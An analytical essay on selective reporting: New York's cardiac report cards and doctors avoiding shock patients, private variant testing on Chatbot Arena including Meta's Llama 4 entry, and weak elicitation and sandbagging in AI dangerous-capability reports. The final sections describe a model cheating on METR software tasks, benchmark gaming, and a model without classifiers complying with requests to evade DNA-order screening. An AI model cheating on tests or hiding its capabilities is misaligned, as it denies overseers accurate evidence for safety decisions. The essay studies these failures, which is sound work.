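Some patients are so likely to die that doctors may fear treating them, however the published death rates are adjusted for risk. One example is patients in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood to the body, often after a heart attack. Angioplasty or surgery may be their best chance, but many die even with treatment. New York publishes death rates for angioplasty and bypass surgery, and shock became the main test case for whether publication was keeping doctors from treating people they could help.

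*Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions* (Moscucci and colleagues, 2005) compared 69,048 angioplasty patients at 34 New York hospitals with 11,374 at eight Michigan hospitals, which shared their results within a quality programme but did not publish them. The death rate was about twice as high in Michigan. However, according to Relias Media's *Study raises concerns on public reporting of data*, the Michigan patients had more serious conditions and were much more likely to have angioplasty soon after a heart attack, cardiac arrest or shock. Moscucci thought this might explain the higher death rate.

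The comparison is consistent with New York's doctors avoiding dangerous cases, but it cannot prove that they did. The eight Michigan hospitals may have attracted difficult patients for other reasons, and the study counted only people who had angioplasty. HealthDay reports that the number of patients having angioplasty for shock fell by 30% in New York from 1997 to 2003 and by 43% in Massachusetts, which also published results, from 2003 to 2005. Doctors avoiding dangerous cases could explain these declines, but so could fewer people going into shock.

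In 2006 New York began leaving patients in shock out of its published reports, at first on a trial basis. The health department said in its surgery report that it wanted doctors to accept these patients without worrying about their own results, and that registry data did not always fully capture their risk. The exclusion removed only 610 of 60,820 heart operations, or 1%, over the three years to November 2015.

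A study by McCabe and others found that the exclusion helped. Among people with a heart attack and shock, the likelihood of having angioplasty rose by 28% in New York after the change and by 9% in the comparison states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). The share of these New York patients who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%, according to Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*. Deaths also fell across the other states, so the exclusion cannot explain the whole improvement.

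Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, reached a less favourable result by matching New York patients with similar ones in Michigan:

| Share of shock patients who had angioplasty | New York | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005, before the exclusion | 31.1% | 41.2% |
| 2006–2007, trial exclusion | 39.8% | 52.6% |
| 2008–2011, permanent exclusion | 40.7% | 57.8% |

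Angioplasty became more common in New York, but its use rose more in Michigan, where the rules had not changed. The gap between the two states widened from 10 to 17 percentage points. Bangalore and colleagues found a similar pattern comparing New York with New Jersey or California, so the choice of Michigan does not explain the disagreement with McCabe. However, they used a national sample of hospital stays, while McCabe used statewide databases. Both studies found that New York's shock patients remained less likely to have angioplasty than those elsewhere.

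A second exclusion had no visible effect. In 2010 New York stopped counting some angioplasty patients who had suffered cardiac arrest and were in a coma. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, studied 26,379 heart attack patients with cardiac arrest, 5,619 of them in New York. The New York patients were 21% less likely than those in other states to have angioplasty before the change and 18% less likely afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The exclusion did not measurably change deaths in hospital either.

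Doctors may have feared treating patients in shock more than the effect on their ratings justified. Healio (2017) describes an analysis of New York's angioplasty data in which including shock patients, or excluding more of them, made no significant difference to the adjusted death rates of hospitals or doctors. If that is right, excluding these patients helps mainly by reassuring doctors, and many were still worried years later. BIDMC's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018) reports a survey of cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts in which 65% said they had avoided a medically needed angioplasty. *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions* adds that these doctors had done so at least twice because of the possible effect on their published results, and that 59% had felt pressure from colleagues to avoid risky cases. Like the earlier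 surveys of surgeons, this one recorded the views of people with a stake in the policy.

Excluding cases also creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a hospital has four deaths among 200 patients and the risk model predicted four. If the hospital reclassifies one of the dead patients, whose predicted risk was 10%, as having been in shock, that patient is excluded. The hospital now has three deaths against 3.9 expected, and its ratio of actual to expected deaths falls from 1 to 0.77. *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients*, in Cardiovascular Business, covers an editorial that calls for strict criteria for shock for this reason, but also suggests that the exclusion may not go far enough. These aims conflict, because a broader exclusion gives hospitals more borderline cases to reclassify. It also removes from the published results more of the patients for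 whom a doctor's skill may matter most.

New York has since tried to protect individual doctors without removing the cases altogether. Starting with the report on 2018 to 2021, the state planned to leave emergency angioplasties out of doctors' personal results but keep them in their hospitals' results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports*. The category covers patients who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest in the previous 24 hours and some patients in shock. The change removes the personal penalty for doctors who have to decide quickly, but a hospital worried about its own rating can still press them to refuse patients. The state intended to watch for unintended effects over four years.

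More recent figures from New York are encouraging. Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, followed patients with a severe type of heart attack and shock at 11 hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors used invasive procedures on 87% of them. The reasons they most often recorded for not doing so were uncertainty about brain damage, the wishes of the patient or family, and other medical problems. Adi and colleagues still suspect that aversion to risk played a part. Medical notes are poor evidence on this, because doctors are unlikely to record that they withheld a procedure to protect their published results.

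The concern extends beyond New York. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study of nearly 179,000 patients at 582 American hospitals from 2019 to 2023. The researchers found signs that risk avoidance linked to quality measures may contribute to unequal access to angioplasty.

### Counting everyone with the illness

A hospital cannot remove patients from a report on heart attacks by refusing to operate on them. In the earlier example, two of the ten refused patients died without surgery, so a report covering all 100 patients would show a death rate of 3.8% instead of 2.0%. Refusing surgery would improve the figures only when it was also better for the patients.

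California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness in the early 1990s. Dranove and colleagues added both states to the analysis that had found a shift toward healthier bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania. They found no robust change in who had surgery or how many people had it. Readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards.

This is only weak evidence that the design works. Wisconsin's reports began in 1991 and California's in 1994, the last year of the data. Both relied on routine hospital discharge records, which contain less clinical detail than New York's registry. The federal government also published similar figures for every state until mid-1992. For these reasons, Dranove and colleagues had expected the reports to have little effect on doctors, good or bad.

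Cleveland's hospitals ran another programme that reported on illnesses, including heart attacks, pneumonia and stroke. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (2016), a systematic review, cites a study by Baker and others that followed Medicare patients there from 1991 to 1997. Changes in death rates at hospitals that the programme had identified as unusually good or bad did not differ significantly from changes at the other hospitals. Reporting by illness may remove the reward for refusing patients without giving hospitals much reason to improve.

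Reporting the death rate among all heart attack patients also makes good surgery harder to see. Only about 16% of elderly heart attack patients had a bypass, so a hospital that cut its death rate after the operation from 4% to 2% would lower the rate among all its heart attack patients by only about 0.3 percentage points. About a third of elderly heart attack patients died within a year, so in a hospital with 500 such patients a year, chance alone would typically move the rate by about two points. People could learn something from such a report about a hospital's heart care as a whole, but almost nothing about its surgeons. Dranove and colleagues hoped that hospitals good at treating heart attacks would also be good at surgery, in which case the report would still help people choose a hospital.

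Hospitals would then have a reason to manipulate who counts as having the illness. A hospital could lower its death rate by recording doubtful, mild cases as heart attacks, since those patients would probably survive. It might also transfer patients who were close to death, if the rules assigned the death to the hospital that received them. A report on heart attacks would also miss most decisions about bypass surgery, since most bypass patients had not recently had a heart attack. Pennsylvania later published results for both heart attacks and bypass surgery, which covers more patients but still leaves out heart patients who had neither.

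### Feedback among surgeons

In 1987, heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed the Northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group. All 23 heart surgeons in the three states took part in its best-known project. The group collected data on every bypass patient, including how sick they were and whether they left hospital alive, and gave the surgeons their results. It also trained the surgeons to find and correct weak points in care, and they visited one another's hospitals to watch colleagues work.

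Deaths in hospital after bypass surgery fell by 24%, according to Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives*. The regional group of hospitals also studied how patients had died, which is more useful to a surgeon than a death rate. A team can learn from a published rate that it is losing too many patients, but it may learn what to change by visiting another hospital. *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (2019) covers 67,942 bypass patients at the group's five medical centres from 1987 to 2017.

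Surgeons have less to fear from a bad result that only their colleagues see, so they should have less reason to refuse sick patients. The available evidence comes from angioplasty. Researchers who followed cardiologists under a non-public reporting system found no significant change in their routine practice in the four weeks after one of their patients had a major complication. They did not establish whether the system improved care.

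Healthcare Economist concludes from the early studies of New York and Pennsylvania that report cards improve quality, and affect which patients doctors choose, only when they are public. If so, keeping them confidential would remove the benefit along with the harm. The fall in deaths in northern New England counts against that view, but the project compared the region only with its own past, without a control group.

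When feedback is confidential, nobody outside can force a poor surgeon to improve or stop. Patients cannot see the results and use them to avoid that surgeon, and colleagues may hesitate to confront someone they work with. Twenty-three surgeons at five hospitals could know one another well enough for confidential feedback to work, but a national programme would have to rely more on rules. Once a hospital used the figures to decide whom to employ, surgeons would again have a reason to avoid risky patients or exaggerate how ill their patients were.

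New York's programme has also always done more than publish results. The committee of doctors that advises the state reviews the data, has visited hospitals and has told some of them to bring in outside consultants. The health department credits the programme with getting hospitals to change how they care for patients. The department also counts it as progress that hospitals have "refined patient criteria" and sent patients to more suitable surgeons. That could mean better matching, or it could include the patient selection that critics complain about.

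### Massachusetts without a report card

*Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) reported that deaths fell about as fast in Massachusetts, which published no results, as in New York. If publication had caused New York's improvement, Massachusetts should have improved less. The paper compared the published results from New York and northern New England with those of patients from 1990, 1992 and 1994 at all 12 Massachusetts hospitals that did heart surgery, apart from one for veterans.

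On that comparison, publication might have contributed almost nothing. The Medicare figures from Peterson and colleagues show a larger difference, with a 33% fall in New York against 19% nationally, but they still suggest that a little over half of New York's improvement would have happened anyway. The remaining 14 percentage points are closer to an upper limit on the effect of publication than an estimate of it, because they include New York's confidential work with hospitals and any shift toward healthier patients. Northern New England's 24% fall also has to be adjusted for improvement that would have happened anyway.

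The federal government released hospital death rates in Massachusetts, as in every other state, until mid-1992, and Massachusetts surgeons could read about what had happened to their colleagues in New York. Ghali and colleagues can therefore show that a state did not need its own report card to improve, but not what would have happened if nobody had published anything.

Massachusetts later adopted public reporting itself. From 2002 it required its heart surgery programmes to join the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' national database and to send the same data to the state. It published hospitals' results for bypass operations from 2002 to 2014 but surgeons' results only up to 2010.

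### Voluntary publication and the later reviews

The society began its own public reporting in 2010, and hospitals in its database can choose whether to take part. Its bypass ratings combine deaths, major complications and whether surgeons followed recommended practice, such as using an artery from the chest wall for the graft. Because the ratings cover more than deaths, a single unlucky case should affect them less. Surgeons are also more likely to trust a system designed by their own profession.

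When reporting is voluntary, hospitals with poor results can choose not to publish them. Suppose 90 of 100 equally sized hospitals have a death rate of 2% and the other ten have a rate of 5%. The overall average is 2.3%, but if the ten stay out, the published average is 2.0%, and the patients who most need a warning do not get one. Readers can treat a missing rating as a bad sign once most hospitals publish, but while few do, it may mean only that a hospital has not bothered to take part.

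Reviews of the wider research tend to favour publication but do not resolve these problems. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) describes the systematic reviews as mostly positive, with possible reductions in deaths, but notes that results vary greatly between studies. Most of the evidence comes from heart procedures in North America. Combining studies makes an estimate more precise, but if those studies counted only patients who had a procedure, the combined result still leaves out those whom doctors turned away.

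## Chatbot Arena: publishing only the best of many tests

On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, several companies privately tested many versions of a model before publishing a score for one of them. This is close to repeating a test until the result looks good. Hospitals cannot do that with a year of operations, although they can stay out of a voluntary report card.

### How votes become a ranking

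University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena scores models using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), leaving ties aside. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

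The ranking seemed hard to cheat because visitors ask new questions every day. Developers quoted it when they announced their models, and the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, but developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. Under an earlier version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena gave developers the results privately and let them withdraw a model during testing.

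Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to measure how much developers used this option. They had records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, but Arena had removed the private models from the data it released. So between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 comparisons of their own, in which they asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so these comparisons should not have affected the ranking.

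"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. The paper found none from academic labs.

Asking a model who made it does not always produce the right answer. Some of Arena's own experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues had to correct the attribution. Of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, 17 named the company at least ten times, but two did so only once. Singh and colleagues could not trace another 14 private models to any developer. Meta's true count could therefore be higher or lower.

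Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than rival models.

### How much choosing the best adds

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points because different visitors vote on each one. A single variant has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is nearly one half. A developer that publishes only the best score can expect it to be about 20 points too high, because the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean.

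Singh and colleagues estimate the error as roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. An error of 10 points therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant, and 3,000 votes reduce it to 6.3 points. The table shows how far the best score can be expected to exceed the variants' true score:

| Equally good variants tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
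| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered the same Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, twice without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size, which was enough to move a model several places.

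They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them.

When variants differ in quality, choosing the best one adds more points, but most of the gain may be real. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error still has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the best will be about 45 points above the average variant. True differences account for 20²/22.4², or 80%, of the variance, so about 36 of the 45 points reflect a better model and the other nine are luck.

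In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper's summary of findings still gives an older figure of 100 points for ten variants. The simulated gain depends heavily on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. They did not have the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not calculate Meta's gain.

Even a real gain can be unfair to competitors. A developer with 27 entries can test which of its variants visitors prefer, while a developer with only one entry has to guess. In another of the simulations, a company with weaker models on average came out ahead of a stronger rival because only the weaker company could choose its best performer.

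### Unequal access to votes

Developers also learn from the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the test questions on Arena and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. This is partly because developers who run their own models see every question sent to those models, while other developers could request only 20% of the data.

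Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the comparisons the researchers collected, compared with a little over 3% for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab. These figures are maximums from daily samples of 100 to 200 comparisons, so they are somewhat inflated, as the best of many scores is, but chance is very unlikely to produce a tenfold gap.

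To test how much Arena data could help a model, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. Another AI model then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. The version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Training on Arena data made the model better at Arena's kind of question but not more knowledgeable. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

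Adding new questions protects a test less if many of them repeat earlier ones. Of the questions Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### The Llama 4 submission

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this score was enough for second place. But the version of Maverick that people could download was a different one.

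LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to check. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. After a correction for style, the model dropped from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

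LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it came 32nd, below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experimental version still ranked fifth after the correction for style, so the two versions probably differed in more than length and formatting. Luck is also unlikely to explain most of a 30-place drop.

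In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. However, Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the model it was giving away.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving Meta to start a company and criticized Meta in the same interview, but the public record of the Arena entry supports his account on this point.

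### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply to Singh and colleagues that disputed most of their claims. It denied having a secret policy or favouring large companies. It said that it had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could enter as many variants as the system had room for. Large labs entered more, it said, because they developed more. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

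Arena also promised that future rules would state explicitly that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear. A small lab that did not know about this option could not have benefited from it.

The two sides are closer on how much luck adds than their exchange suggests. Arena simulated 50 tests with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points. The formula that Singh and colleagues use gives 18, but that is an upper bound. The more exact figure in the table above is 14.

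Arena objected mainly to the much larger figure from the original simulation. Its technical comment, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the researchers failed to separate luck from real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This objection is good as long as the developer releases the model it found, but with Llama 4, Meta had released a different model.

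Arena added that the effect of luck disappears as visitors cast new votes. It does eventually, but slowly if the old votes still count. After another 2,000 votes, a model chosen for a lucky score over its first 3,000 would keep 60% of the points it gained by luck.

Arena correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical Aya models were within each other's margins of error. This does not conflict with the finding that a developer can gain places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score.

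The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure excludes models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions. Singh and colleagues report those separately, at 29.7%, for a combined share of nearly 39%.

Arena rejected the training experiment as evidence about its own leaderboard because ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. The experiment still shows that the data helps with questions of this kind, but the gain among real visitors could be smaller. Arena also said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

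### What Arena has changed

Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to comparisons involving models that appear less often, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In September 2025 it began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated in April 2026, sets rules that directly address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a ranking shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired, and a developer can no longer stop the test of a public model or withhold its score.

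Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and publish none of them. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants. Arena has a commercial reason not to change this, because the labs it ranks also pay it for private testing, according to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra.

In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting that a task is finished. If developers can test several variants on this index before release, they could publish only the best score here too.

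### Registering tests or publishing every version

Unpublished variants are missing from the record much as refused patients are missing from a surgeon's death rate. Singh and colleagues want Arena to permanently publish the score of every version submitted and to limit how many a provider can test privately, for example to three at once. The limit would only partly fix the problem. In the example with 1,200 votes per variant, the best of three is still expected to score 8 points too high, compared with 20 for the best of 27. The expected error could exceed 8 points if a developer could test one group of three after another.

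Another option is to register tests in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Before voting starts, a developer would state how many versions it is testing and which one it plans to release. Because the developer would choose that version before seeing any votes, its score would not be inflated by picking the luckiest result. If the developer released a different version, readers would know how many it had chosen from and could discount the score.

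Both remedies have drawbacks. Publishing every score could reveal information about models still in development to competitors, and Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test privately. Arena could wait to publish the scores until the developer releases the finished model. Developers might respond by using their own paid voters to choose among variants. Picking a lucky result would at least no longer inflate the public score, because Arena's visitors would judge the chosen version afresh.

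Arena could also let developers test as much as they like but count only votes cast after release. Developers would still get useful feedback, and a version's luck in earlier testing would no longer raise its published score, but readers would not learn how many versions had failed. None of these measures would ensure that the tested model is the released one, so the rule that Arena adopted after Llama 4 would still be necessary.

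Developers want high scores on Arena, so they have no reason to hold a model back. The case is evidence of selective reporting, not of weak elicitation. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a low score is reassuring, a developer could publish the lowest of 27 scores instead of the highest. The same register would expose this, but it would not reveal weak elicitation, which can happen even when a developer tests only one version.

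## Dangerous-capability tests in developers' model reports: weak elicitation and sandbagging

A model with a 10% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each independent attempt scores 10% if testers give it one attempt, and 65% if they give it ten and count any success. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards at 50% would have to add them only if it used the ten-attempt test.

Extra attempts do not always raise a score this much. A model that scores 10% on 100 tasks with one attempt at each may have a one-in-ten chance at every task, or it may always solve the same ten tasks and never solve the other ninety. Ten attempts per task would raise the first model's score to about 65% but leave the second's at 10%. Readers cannot tell which kind of model it is from the single-attempt score alone.

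### Attempts, tools, time and extra training

Google DeepMind gave its model a single attempt at its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the result with several attempts and got about 0.72. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety practices, gave this example in the June 2025 critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI and Anthropic were still allowing one attempt on tests of this kind, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. Allowing several attempts is more realistic because a researcher can run a model many times and keep the best program.

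Stein-Perlman also found a case in which a developer and an outside tester had tested the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so effort may not explain all of the difference between testers. But *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, cites a similar METR result from 2024, in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on some tasks.

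Models sometimes fail these tests for trivial reasons. Stein-Perlman mentions models that lacked a crucial tool, gave up too early or put the answer in the wrong format, all of which a real user could fix. OpenAI tested Deep Research on a set of professional-level hacking challenges without letting it use the internet, which an attacker would have, and it solved 70% of them. Anthropic's hacking tests gave models a terminal and a code editor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

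Outside testers usually have little time. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had one week with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for its review that September. Someone planning an attack may have months, and can use prompting methods that others discover after the model's release.

Test results are hardest to interpret when the model has had extra training. A tester can train a model on examples of a dangerous task to bring out an ability that prompts miss, but the training may also teach the model something it could not do before. Redwood Research notes that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn some of the behaviours that testers worry about if someone trained it on them. Training can also lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. AI agents working on RE-Bench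 checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one using its own methods.

### Safeguards on or off

In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the result depended almost entirely on which safeguards were on. OpenAI provided several versions of the same model. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get. Others lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous biological answers, but kept the model's own training to refuse. A "railfree" version had neither. One of SecureBio's tests asked the model to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA:

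| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full safeguards | 100% |
| Classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |

A model report that covered only tests with all the safeguards on would have shown a perfect record throughout. SecureBio switched off the classifiers and found that the model itself almost never refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models. It gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, more than two weeks before release, and OpenAI then supplied the updated version. This feedback was confidential, like the feedback the surgeons in northern New England gave one another, and the public learned about it afterwards. The perfect score after the fix is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew by then which test the model had failed.

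In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at or with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers should publish test results from both before and after safeguards are added. Only tests with safeguards on can show whether the safeguards work. Among the reports they examined, mostly for models from 2024, only OpenAI's report on o1 included both sets of results. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, Google reported only results with safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its R1 model.

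They then tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They rewrote those questions as dangerous requests to see how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15%.

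If knowledge and compliance are independent, o1 would correctly answer at most 11% of dangerous requests and Gemini at most 7%. Without refusals, o1 would correctly answer 70% to 75% and Gemini 45%. The two models therefore look similar while their safeguards hold but differ considerably if the safeguards fail. Bowen and colleagues chose the cut-offs for high knowledge (60%) and high compliance (20%) arbitrarily and present the exercise only as an illustration.

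Refusals also make a model's score depend on which questions are counted. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, it scores 60% by that method and 36% if refusals count as wrong. The 60% is closer to what the model knows if the refused questions are like the rest, but they probably aren't, since a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous ones. A railfree version avoids this problem because it answers nearly everything.

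Outsiders who test a model through its public service may not know that a safeguard is interfering. *FUSE* (2026) studied twelve models and found that a measure of silent filtering by the companies hosting them ranged from 0% to 78.6%. A low score from such a test may reflect the filter more than the model's capabilities.

Results from tests run with safeguards on also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats a set of 542 biology prompts on released models. Most results were stable over a month, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November.

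### The choice of tasks and scoring rules

OpenAI's report on o3 included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory experiments. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the newer model appeared no better. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question, and an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. SecureBio, which made the test, later published a harder format in which the model must select every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that scores in the easier format had reached a ceiling.

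The harder format lowered both scores but revealed more about the difference between the models. A developer could therefore hide progress by choosing a test that is too easy, as well as one that is too hard. OpenAI was probably not trying to do this, because SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report.

Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested the same way. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long. R&D World reports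 that discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

### Complaints about the 2025 reports

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that developers did not explain why their results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI concluded that o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but the model matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance or stating what score would have worried it. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant.

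Weak elicitation was a secondary complaint with less evidence to support it. Stein-Perlman called the examples cherry-picked, because developers published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that some scores were far too low, but not how common this was.

The critique appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter defended high thresholds. The commenter argued that a model could do very well on the tests then in use without being dangerous, because the tests did not require long-term memory or learning on the job, as a real weapons project would. On this view, weak elicitation matters less, because even an accurate score would overstate the danger. Another commenter said they had used Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws, and so thought Anthropic's hacking results were too low, but gave no details.

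Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more systematically, checking them against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its criteria include whether a report explains the threat, states which version of the model the developer tested, describes the elicitation and gives a human comparison. For most of the tests, two researchers judged each item separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

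At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 items in the overall comparison, but individual tests did worse. OpenAI's best-documented test fully or partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's.

Seven items appeared in none of the reports, including an example question, a full description of the developer's elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The Opus 4 report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions called for simple facts or for planning.

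Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and leaving out expert scores was especially misleading. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison flatters the model because they took the expert score from the harder format of the test, but the overall picture is still very different from the one in the chart.

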